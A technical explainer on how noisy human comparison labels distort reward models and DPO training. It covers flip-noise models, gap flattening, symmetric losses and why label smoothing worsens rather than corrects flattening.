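# Data augmentation and label smoothing as defences against noisy human comparisons

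## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the ways the labels go wrong

Many AI systems learn what people want from comparisons. A person looks at two outputs for the same prompt or task, such as two chatbot answers, and labels one as better. The two outputs and the label form a comparison, or preference pair. Developers collect thousands of these pairs and use them to train a reward model, in practice a neural network, that gives each output a single score. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

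Some of the labels are wrong, some record a choice that could have gone either way, and occasionally someone falsifies them on purpose. Researchers have adapted several existing methods for training on unreliable labels to comparisons. Label smoothing trains the model towards, say, 95% certainty instead of 100%. Data augmentation makes extra training examples from the existing ones. Other methods correct for an estimated error rate or limit the influence of any one label. Whether these methods recover people's actual preferences or only shrink the differences between scores depends a good deal on how the labels went wrong.

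### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over an average judgement. To get from judgements to scores, the researchers needed an assumption about how the two relate. They took the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of the first output minus the score of the second. The model assumes that people prefer the first output with probability

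σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the difference in points standing for the chance that one player beats the other.

Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. It minimises the logistic loss, which is −log σ(Δ) when the label favours the first output and −log σ(−Δ) when it favours the second. At a gap of 4, the loss is about 0.02 for a label that agrees with the scores and about 4.02 for one that contradicts them, so a single wrong label on a clear pair has a strong effect on training.

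Suppose many people label the same pair and a share p of them choose the first output. The average loss is then lowest when the learned gap Δ equals log(p/(1 − p)), so the method infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose against it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives this result and its consequence that anything that shifts the recorded share also shifts the learned gap. A three-to-one split gives a gap of 1.10. A unanimous vote gives no finite gap, because a larger one always fits slightly better, and only regularisation or the end of training stops the growth.

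### Two uses of the result

The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning with a penalty. The developer maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a fixed reference model. The penalty keeps the system near the kind of outputs on which the reward model learned its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the known solution. For a prompt x and an output y, the best policy is

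π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where "policy" means the trained model's distribution over outputs and π_ref is the reference. For any two outputs, training multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.5, a gap of 2 makes the better output about 55 times likelier relative to the worse one than it was before, and a gap of 1 only about seven times. So the sizes of the gaps affect the final system as well as their signs.

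Rafailov and colleagues' own contribution, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model. They solve the formula above for the reward, which gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so that term cancels and the reward gap becomes a difference between two scaled log-probability ratios. A developer can put this difference straight into the logistic loss and train the language model itself. The scaled ratio is DPO's implicit reward. Label noise enters both DPO and an explicit reward model through the recorded share of choices, so most of the remedies have a version for each.

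The equivalence assumes that the language model can represent whatever policy the formula calls for. When it can't, DPO can rank responses wrongly because of how often each pair was compared, even if the labels are not wrong. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a counterexample with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. With 50 comparisons of the first response against the third and five of each of the other two pairs, DPO gave the best response the lowest probability, 21%. With ten comparisons of each pair, it gave the same response the highest, 48%.

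### Five things that go by the name of noise

When a choice is close, the label varies by chance, so someone who slightly prefers one of two summaries may pick the other on a different day. The Bradley-Terry model represents this variation as a probability. The aim is to estimate that probability rather than to restore a single correct label, and the minority choices are evidence for it. Cleaning them out of the data would make a slight preference look absolute.

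Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count every label that contradicts a gold-standard reward as noise, including labels that differ through chance variation. They found that, at equal noise rates, random flips and chance variation did about the same harm to the trained model. But their simulation always has a gold reward, and they measured harm as a lower win rate under that reward, so the simulation cannot include choices with no right answer. The distinction between random flips and chance variation may still matter for those choices.

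Careless mistakes are different because there is a correct label, the one the annotator meant to record. Under Bradley-Terry, contrary labels become rarer as the reward gap grows, but a slip is as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. Christiano and colleagues included such mistakes in their model from the start by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers are right, so this means a 5% chance of a reversed label. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) draws the same contrast and adds that mistakes inject labels "that no reward function can explain". That is a little too strong for any single label, since the contrary choice has some probability at every finite gap, but it is true of a constant rate of contrary labels at every gap.

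Labels can also conflict because people really disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of disagreement in two datasets and traced most of it to matters such as length, format and ambiguous prompts, and only a minority to error. In one example, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Which is better depends on the reader, so there is a correct label for each annotator but not for the group. A single reward model can't represent this difference. If 60% of people strongly prefer the long answer and 40% strongly prefer the short one, the fitted reward gap is 0.41, the same as if everyone mildly preferred the long one.

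Systematic bias pushes labels in one direction. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an annotator who favours answers from GPT-4 over those from GPT-3 regardless of quality. If the developer wanted labels to reflect quality, there is a correct label, but collecting more labels from the same people will not reveal it. The reward model's fit will not expose the bias either, because the model can reproduce such an annotator's labels perfectly by adding a constant to the score of every GPT-4 answer. This makes the bias harder to detect than carelessness.

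Whether a difference between raters is bias or disagreement depends on whose judgement is supposed to count. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between what raters report and what they truly judge. By that definition, a liberal and a conservative with different standards make no errors if each applies their own consistently when rating the tone of a political text. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out two formal models. The first assumes one truth per item and splits the error into the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and passing lapses such as fatigue. The second allows the truth to differ between annotators. A stable political leaning counts as error in the first model but can be part of the truth in the second, so the developer has to choose between them.

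A deliberately flipped label still has a correct version, which is the one an honest annotator gave or would have given. Unlike careless errors, deliberate flips need not follow any convenient statistical pattern, because an attacker can choose which labels to reverse.

All five assume that somebody had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt this for part of the data. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure described above.) One annotator in their material rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They accept that someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, but they object that a probability model treats that person the same as someone who has no view or who reacts to wording or presentation order. They also found that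 inconsistency need not average out. In one set of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. This difference rules out symmetric scatter around a common mean, but it does not show that the more consistent half was right.

### Three ways to write the errors down

Most remedies work with a flip rate, ε, the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the intended one. In the simplest case every comparison has the same rate, and the chance that the record favours the first output is

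(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ).

This is uniform flip noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use it in *Provably Robust DPO* with a flip rate ε below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information. Their theory assumes the rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. The model describes careless mistakes well but describes the other four kinds of error badly.

A second noise model assigns one error rate to pairs in which the first output is better and another to pairs in which the second is. An annotator who favours whichever output appears first would produce this pattern. Nishimori and colleagues prove that for a reward model the average loss is the same as under uniform noise at the average rate, because swapping the two outputs and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. The result is intuitive when the annotator favours the first position, since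 shuffling the order before annotation gives every pair the same average error rate.

Their GPT-4 example needs a qualification, because shuffling removes bias tied to an answer's position but not bias tied to the answer itself. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the better answer in 80% of pairs, and the annotator labels all of those correctly but gets 40% of the rest wrong. The average flip rate is 8%, and after shuffling it is 8% in both positions. But every wrong label is still on a pair where GPT-3 wrote the better answer, and the flip rate for those pairs is still 40%.

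That bias calls for the most general model, instance-dependent noise, in which the probability of a flip depends on the pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe annotation as a Bradley-Terry choice that expresses the person's intention, followed by a possible flip with an external cause, such as distraction or malicious alteration. They let the probability of a flip depend on features such as response length, reasoning that long texts tire the reader. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) treat uniform noise as the special case where this probability is constant, and try several other noise functions. One flips labels more often the more alike two robot trajectories are, and another flips the labels on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps.

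Instance-dependent noise is such a broad category that it includes even ordinary chance variation, if the higher-scoring output is treated as the "true" label. The flip rate is then 27% when the scores differ by 1 and 2% when they differ by 4. The same labels can therefore be explained either as accurate reports of a close choice or as frequent errors about a clear one.

### Simulated teachers

Researchers cannot look up a real person's true reward, so many experiments replace the person with a program. These programs usually come from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for simulated robots. Each of its "teachers" compares two short clips using the task's known reward, but with one defect.

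| Teacher | How it labels a pair of clips | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher total reward | No defect |
| Stochastic | Picks by Bradley-Terry probabilities | Rationality constant of 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses the oracle's label at random | ε = 0.1 |
| Myopic | Discounts earlier moments in the clip | Factor of 0.9 per time step |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the totals are close | Threshold of 10% of the agent's current average return, scaled to clip length |
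| Skip | Discards the pair if both totals are low | Same threshold |

Only the mistake teacher produces uniform flip noise. The myopic teacher has a strong systematic bias. In a clip of 50 steps, it gives the first step about 0.6% of the weight it gives the last. The equal and skip teachers introduce no wrong labels. Consistent with this, the two learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the oracle, equal and skip teachers and often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic ones. On walking on four legs, a hard task, ties and skipped pairs even helped more than perfect labels.

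These teachers are still in use. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five defects to every query at once, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to its own robot tasks. But they may not resemble people closely. Li and colleagues note that a non-expert may not notice that two clips are nearly alike, and will then give an unreliable preference where the equal teacher reports a tie. Gao and colleagues consider the myopic, skip and equal teachers unrealistic for text, because readers do not usually judge an answer by its ending and annotators often have no option to declare a tie. The standard teachers also do not differ about what is good, and none is malicious, so doing well against the mistake teacher shows only that a method can handle careless errors.

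### What an agreement rate leaves open

For real annotators, the most commonly available figure is how often two of them agree, but this doesn't directly give the flip rate. Suppose two people label the same pairs independently and agree 70% of the time.

In one account, every pair has a clearly better output and each annotator errs with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

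(1 − e)² + e² = 0.7, which gives e ≈ 0.18.

The error rate differs from the 30% disagreement rate. In the other account, annotators make no errors. Every pair is a close choice, each annotator picks the better output with probability p, and two honest annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.7 gives p ≈ 0.82. The equation and its solution are the same as in the account where annotators err.

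The two accounts imply different rewards. In the first, the true gaps are very large and 18% of the labels need correcting. In the second, the true gap is log(0.82/0.18), about 1.5, and every label should stay as it is. Correcting for an assumed 18% flip rate is right under the first account, but under the second it turns moderate preferences into near-certainties. Leaving the labels alone is right under the second account but understates every gap under the first.

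More annotators per pair would not show whether an 82/18 split comes from close choices or careless errors, since both predict that split however many people vote. The split could also arise because 82% of people firmly prefer one output and 18% firmly prefer the other. Asking the same people again would reveal this third case, because they would repeat their answers, but it would not separate carelessness from close choices. Chains of comparisons could separate those two. If A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A should beat C about 95% of the time. If the preferences are clear and 18% of labels are flipped, A should beat C only 82% of the time.

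Few datasets allow either check. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator for each example or merge several judgements into one consensus label. Estimating a flip rate for such data requires information from outside the labels or an assumption about what the clean preferences look like.

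## What it means to recover a preference, and what it means to flatten one

Suppose a developer knows from outside information that annotators reversed one label in five at random. The developer still needs a standard for judging whether a method has dealt with those errors. Researchers use three, and a method can meet one while failing another.

### Order, gaps and policy

A reward model has the right order if it scores one output above another whenever the true reward does. Nishimori and colleagues call such a reward rank-preserving. A stronger requirement is that the gaps between scores match the true gaps in size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each gap corresponds to exactly one choice probability, so a reward model with the right gaps also predicts how often people will choose each output. A reward that doubles every true gap keeps the right order, but it predicts that people will choose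 the better output 98% of the time when they actually choose it 88% of the time. The remaining standard is whether the trained policy produces outputs with a high true reward.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses in the right order. A developer wants to use the reward to pick out good responses, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would lead to the same choices. Predicting choice probabilities as well is potentially harder. The paper compares this to ordinary classification, where people rely on neural networks for their accuracy even though the networks are overconfident.

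That works when the developer only has to pick the best of several known outputs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that order is not enough when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure outcome worth 2 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 0. The agent should take the gamble, which is worth 2.4 on average. If a reward model keeps the order but scores outcomes 0, 2 and 4 as 0, 1 and 1.3, the gamble averages only 0.78, so the agent takes the sure outcome, which scores 1. A chatbot developer has the same problem when comparing two systems by their average scores over many prompts, if one system is much better on a few prompts and the other is slightly better on most.

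Skalse and colleagues also prove that noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones. Perfect comparisons reveal the order of the outputs but little about the distances between them, whereas the frequency of Bradley-Terry errors reveals the distances too. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and assumes unlimited data. Random flips add contrary choices unrelated to distance, so they damage the information about distance in particular.

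A reward model with errors can still choose good outputs. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, measure a policy by its regret, which is the true reward of the best output minus that of the output with the highest learned score, averaged over prompts. Their upper bound on regret depends on how clearly people prefer the best output to its alternatives. Cutting the squared error of the learned reward a thousandfold lowers the bound only tenfold if nothing is assumed about this, but nearly a thousandfold if the best output almost always wins by a clear margin. So where preferences are clear, a developer can tolerate a good deal of error in the learned reward gaps between outputs.

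### What random flips do to the gaps

For a pair with true gap Δ, the recorded share of labels for the first output under uniform flip noise simplifies to

ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

Ordinary training takes no account of the flips and fits the log-odds of that share, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)):

fitted gap = logit(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)).

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive this relation for reward models and a matching one for DPO's implicit reward. With one label in five reversed, it gives these values:

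| True gap | Intended share for the better output | Recorded share | Fitted gap | Fitted gap ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 51.5% | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 0.33 |

However large the true gap, the recorded share stays below 80%, so the fitted gap stays below log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. This flattening shrinks all gaps towards zero, and large ones proportionally more. No single rescaling undoes it. Multiplying the fitted gaps by 3.03 brings the largest one in the table back to 4, but turns the true gap of 2 into 2.99 and the true gap of 1 into 1.73.

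Wang and colleagues give the exact inverse for a pair with fitted gap g. Writing a for ε/(1 − ε), the true gap is

Δ = log((e^g − a) / (1 − a·e^g)).

Near the ceiling, this formula is very sensitive to the fitted gap. At a flip rate of 20%, a fitted gap of 1.32 implies a true gap of 4.0, and a fitted gap of 1.38 implies one of 6.4. These fitted gaps correspond to recorded shares of 78.9% and 79.9%, so telling them apart takes very many labels even when the developer knows ε exactly.

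Large reward gaps are hard to measure even from clean labels, because the choice probabilities are all close to 100%. Sun and colleagues conclude from their error bound that annotators should compare outputs fairly close in reward. But labels contradict the true order most often on close pairs. In the same work, a tenfold increase in the variance of the true rewards raises the share of correctly ordered labels from 67% to 84%. A developer who wants accurate gaps would therefore collect different comparisons from one who wants an accurate order.

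### How flattening can reverse an order

For a single pair, a label-flip rate below 50% cannot change which output is preferred. But a reward model also ranks outputs that nobody compared with each other, and flattening can put those in the wrong order.

Suppose four outputs have true rewards a = 4, b = 3.9, d = 2 and c = 0, and annotators compare only a with c, b with d, and d with c. The true gaps are 4, 1.9 and 2. With a flip rate of 20%, the fitted gaps are 1.32, 0.95 and 0.99. Fixing c at 0 puts a at 1.32, d at 0.99 and b at 0.99 + 0.95 = 1.94. The model ranks b above a because the flips shrank the single large gap between a and c by two-thirds, but shrank each of the two moderate gaps connecting b to c through d by only about half.

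The mistake does little harm here, since b is nearly as good as a and the regret is 0.1. But if the true reward of a were 10, its fitted score would still be below 1.39, and the model would rank an output worth 3.9 above it. The developer also cannot repair the finished scores with the inverse formula. The fitted gap of 1.94 between b and c exceeds the ceiling for any single pair, so the formula would require taking the logarithm of a negative number. Any correction has to be made during training, before the gaps add up.

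Neither the flips nor the sparse comparisons would cause this reversal alone. Without flips, the same three comparisons give scores of 4 for a and 3.9 for b. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove more generally, in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, that when the model is correct, the fitted scores converge to the true ones for a wide range of comparison designs, including uneven ones. If annotators compared all six pairs equally often, uniform flips would leave the order intact, because the Bradley-Terry fit would then rank outputs by their average share of wins, and flips pull every average towards 50% by the same factor.

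Even balanced comparisons fail if the win rates do not come from a single score. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 90% of the time. Player 1 is the favourite in every match, but player 2 gets the higher Elo score because it wins 65% of its games on average, against player 1's 60%.

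The comparisons used to train language models are about as uneven as comparisons can be. Sun and colleagues contrast a public chatbot ranking, which had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with reward modelling, where each response typically appears in one comparison. The pairs in reward modelling are connected by the network's tendency to give similar scores to similar texts, not by explicit chains like the one from c through d to b. The four-output example shows that flattening can reverse an order, but how often it does so in a large reward model depends on how that network generalises.

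### What a right order guarantees

Nishimori and colleagues prove that a rank-preserving reward, one that orders outputs as the true reward does, is enough to improve on the reference policy. They assume that the reference policy gives every output nonzero probability and that at least two outputs differ in true reward. KL-regularised training multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward. If r is rank-preserving, better outputs get larger factors, so probability moves from worse outputs to better ones and the average true reward rises. The gain equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the factor. DPO has the same guarantee if its implicit reward is rank-preserving.

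But an improved policy may still be far from the best available one. Suppose the reference policy produces the better of two answers 1% of the time, the true gap is 4 and β is 1. Training on the true reward raises the 1% to 36%, while training on the flattened gap of 1.32 raises it to about 4%, even though both resulting policies satisfy the theorem.

In a companion theorem, Nishimori and colleagues state that minimising a classification-calibrated loss yields a rank-preserving reward, provided that majorities follow the true reward and every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for any single pair, the reward gap that minimises its average value favours the output most people prefer. Nearly all common losses meet this condition.

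This needs one more condition, because the best gaps for the separate pairs must also fit together as differences between scores. Bertrand and colleagues' three players meet all the stated assumptions, yet minimising the logistic loss still ranks them wrongly. The same is true of the four outputs above once annotators compare the missing pairs a few times. Clean Bradley-Terry labels satisfy the extra condition under the logistic loss, but flipped labels break it. For example, the fitted gaps for two steps of 2 add up to 1.97, while the fitted gap for a single step of 4 is 1.32. The sigmoid and ramp losses, two of those that Nishimori and colleagues recommend, avoid this problem because a correctly ordered reward with wide enough gaps gets arbitrarily close to their minimum on every pair at once.

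Both theorems also assume unlimited data, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge. With finite data, flips mean that learning even the order of a pair takes more judgements. If the true gap is 0.1, the preferred option should win 52.5% of judgements, and it takes about 1,600 judgements to distinguish that share from an even split by two standard errors. At a flip rate of 20%, the share falls to 51.5% and the number needed rises to about 4,400.

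### Losses that recover probabilities and losses that recover only order

The loss determines whether training can recover gaps at all. The table shows the gap that minimises each average loss when 60% or 90% of labels favour the first output. Each formula gives the loss for a label that favours the first output.

| Loss | Formula | Best gap at 60% | Best gap at 90% | What the gap reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
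| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−Δ)) | 0.41 | 2.20 | Probability |
| Exponential | e^(−Δ) | 0.20 | 1.10 | Probability |
| Squared | (Δ − 1)² | 0.20 | 0.80 | Probability |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − Δ) | 1 | 1 | Order only |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, ½ − Δ/2)) | Any gap of 1 or more | Any gap of 1 or more | Order only |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^Δ) | No finite value | No finite value | Order only |

With the logistic, exponential and squared losses, a larger majority produces a larger gap Δ, and a known formula converts the gap back into a probability. For the squared loss, that formula is (1 + Δ)/2. With the other three losses, a bare majority and a near-unanimous one lead to the same answer. Nishimori and colleagues note that every symmetric loss, including the ramp and sigmoid losses, has this limitation.

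When the logistic loss is trained on flipped labels, it recovers the probability of the recorded label instead of the intended preference, which is what flattening means. To recover the intended preference, the developer must know or estimate the flip rate. A symmetric loss doesn't require the flip rate, because uniform flips leave its minimiser unchanged, but it does not recover the sizes of the preference gaps even when the labels are clean. A developer who does not know the flip rate can therefore try to recover the order of the preferences, but has no direct way to recover the gaps.

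### When flattened gaps do harm

In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect the choice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for this use, whatever the gaps between its scores.

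KL-regularised training is different because it depends on Δ/β, so shrinking a gap has the same effect as raising β. A 20% flip rate has the same effect on a true gap of 4 as multiplying β by 3.0, and on a true gap of 1 as multiplying β by 1.8. As a result, the policy stays closer to the reference than the developer intended.

Lowering β only partly compensates. If the developer divides β by 3.03 so that a gap of 4 has its proper effect, a gap of 1 acts like a gap of 1.73. The policy then puts too much weight on slight improvements relative to avoiding serious failures. This could be a real problem where rare bad outputs matter most, even though the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

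Flattening can also slow training. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that policy-gradient training, the usual reinforcement learning method, takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, where the variance measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own typical outputs lie. If every gap between scores shrank to a third of its size, the variance would fall ninefold and the bound would roughly double.

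One test of this used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. It compared a compressed version of the true reward, which had values closer together but the same ranking, with five ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. Across the handful of rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

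Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on a common scale before training, so a change of units cannot explain the difference. But they compressed the reward deliberately rather than by flipping labels, and the effect may not be the same size with flipped labels. It is also an effect on early training. With longer training, the less accurate rewards stop helping sooner and can begin to lower the true reward, as the policy learns to exploit their errors.

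### Checks that separate recovery from flattening

Accuracy on clean labels is the most common measure, and it tests only whether the reward ranks each pair correctly. If flipped training labels shrink every reward gap without reversing any pair, accuracy does not change. The test labels have to be clean because, if a fifth of them are reversed, a perfectly ordered reward scores 80% even when every pair has an obvious winner.

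Testing the gaps requires several judgements of the same pair, so the developer can compare the predicted probability with the share of people who chose each output. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of this type on language models that act as judges, with ten judgements for each of 1,000 prompts. One baseline, temperature scaling, divides a model's log-odds by a single constant. It reduced the mean squared error of Gemma-2-9B's predicted probabilities from 0.116 to 0.084 but left agreement with the majority at 80.7%, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have missed the improvement. The ten judgements came from another language model prompted with varied personas, so the experiment illustrates the method but is weaker evidence about people.

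Checking a model against repeated judgements works only when those judgements are made more carefully than the training labels. If the people who supply them make careless mistakes at the same rate as the original annotators, a flattened model will look perfectly calibrated, because it predicts the flawed votes correctly.

A developer can get a hint more easily from the distribution of the fitted gaps. Uniform flips would produce many gaps just below a common limit of log((1 − ε)/ε), and few beyond it. But strong regularisation and short training also keep gaps small, and some datasets do consist of close pairs. Annotators' own ratings of how strongly they prefer an output can help to distinguish these cases. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audits such ratings in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. When the other annotators of a pair agreed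 on which output was better, stronger ratings from them predicted better agreement from an annotator whose rating was held out. The ratings therefore contain information about strength. The audit does not establish that the steps of the rating scale are equally far apart, so a developer can use the ratings to check whether large gaps belong to strong preferences, but not to measure how large the gaps should be.

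The most direct way to check the policy is to retune β for each method and then compare the true reward. Multiplying all rewards and β by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. If the developer varies β and plots true reward against KL divergence from the reference, a method that only rescales the gaps will therefore trace the same curve as ordinary training. A method that corrects the order, or the relative sizes of the gaps, can reach a higher curve. Razin and colleagues saw this kind of difference, with more accurate reward models typically reaching a given true reward at a lower divergence.

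Many comparisons omit this step. Nishimori and colleagues, for example, used β = 0.1 for every method in their language-model experiments, so some of the differences in win rate may come from differences in effective β. Outside simulations there is also no true reward to plot, so the developer needs new, careful human judgements of the outputs at each setting of β.

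## Label smoothing

Ordinary training treats every recorded label as certain. Label smoothing changes the target of 1 to 1 − s and the target of 0 to s, where the smoothing rate s is a small number the developer picks. It takes one line of code and doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong, so people often try it first on noisy comparisons. With plenty of data it makes flattening worse, because it changes the targets exactly as extra random flips would. It can still help when data are limited because it prevents overconfidence, but it does not correct any errors.

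### From image classes to pairs

Label smoothing comes from image classification. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and used the method to reduce overconfidence rather than to handle wrong labels. They took a tenth of the target probability away from the labelled class and spread it evenly over all 1,000, which lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

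A comparison has only two classes, so everything that smoothing takes from the recorded answer goes to the opposite one. For a label that favours the first output, the smoothed logistic loss is

−(1 − s) · log σ(Δ) − s · log σ(−Δ).

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed this loss for DPO's implicit reward in a 2023 note on noisy preferences, and it is known as conservative DPO. It rests on the idea that if a label is wrong with probability ε, the model should assign the labelled preference a probability of at most 1 − ε. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes the smoothing rate as the probability that a label is noisy and allows values from 0 to 0.5. Replacing the implicit rewards with an explicit reward model's scores gives the smoothed reward-model loss.

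Published smoothing rates are hard to compare because papers use different conventions. Here, the smoothing rate is the share of the target given to the answer that wasn't recorded. In the B-Pref experiments, Lee and colleagues trained on 0.9y + 0.05, where y is the recorded label. This turns 1 into 0.95 and 0 into 0.05, so the smoothing rate is 0.05. In the image-classification convention, a setting of 0.1 also gives a rate of 0.05 with two classes, because a tenth of the target is split evenly between them and half of it returns to the recorded answer. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole tenth to the other answer, so its setting of 0.1 is a smoothing rate of 0.1.

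Lee and colleagues say their formula follows Christiano and colleagues, who assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. But Christiano and colleagues multiplied the model's predicted probability by 0.9 and added 0.05, whereas Lee and colleagues did this to the label, which reverses the effect. Suppose 5% of labels are flipped and the true reward gap is 4. With unlimited data, adjusting the prediction recovers the gap of 4, ordinary training gives 2.65, and smoothing the labels gives 2.10.

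### Smoothing repeats the noise

If a share q of the recorded labels for a pair favour the first output, the average smoothed loss is lowest when the predicted probability is

s + (1 − 2s) · q.

This is the formula for uniform flip noise with s in place of ε. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, prove it as the point where training settles. Random flips at rate ε followed by smoothing at rate s therefore have the same effect as a single flip rate of ε + s − 2εs. A flip rate of 20% and a smoothing rate of 0.1 combine to 26%:

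| True gap | Clean labels, s = 0.1 | 20% flips, no smoothing | 20% flips, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

The maximum fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. If a developer responds to noise by smoothing more, the resulting reward model looks as if it had been trained on labels from more careless annotators.

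Smoothing can put outputs in the wrong order even when every label is clean. In the earlier example of four outputs and three comparisons, with a smoothing rate of 0.1, the best output, a, scores 2.05, while the slightly worse b scores 1.42 + 1.36 = 2.78 through d.

To undo the flips, the smoothing rate would have to be negative. Setting the formula above equal to the intended share gives s = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −1/3 for a flip rate of 20%. The targets are then 4/3 for a recorded 1 and −1/3 for a recorded 0. *To Smooth or Not? When Label Smoothing Meets Label Noise* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls this negative label smoothing and shows that several established corrections for noisy labels are closely related to it.

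In the TRL library, Hugging Face uses the same setting, `label_smoothing`, for conservative DPO and a variant called robust DPO, and describes it in both cases as the probability that a label is noisy. This is misleading because robust DPO corresponds to negative smoothing. With 20% of labels flipped and unlimited data, a setting of 0.2 would shrink a true gap of 2 to 0.56 under conservative DPO but recover the full 2 under robust DPO.

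### Why it can help when labels are few

These results assume that each pair has enough labels to establish the recorded share preferring each response. Reward models are usually trained on one label per pair, which is equivalent to a unanimous vote, so a network large enough to memorise its training data can keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between the two rewards without limit. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) describes this problem in DPO, where the implicit rewards overfit and trend towards infinite magnitude.

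Label smoothing makes the loss lowest at a finite gap Δ. With smoothing rate s, the slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − (1 − s), which reaches zero when the predicted probability is 1 − s. This happens at a gap of 2.94 when s is 0.05 and 2.20 when s is 0.1. Beyond that point, training reduces the gap. Wang, Gan and colleagues show the same effect by rewriting the smoothed loss as the ordinary loss plus s · Δ, which penalises the gap in the direction of the label.

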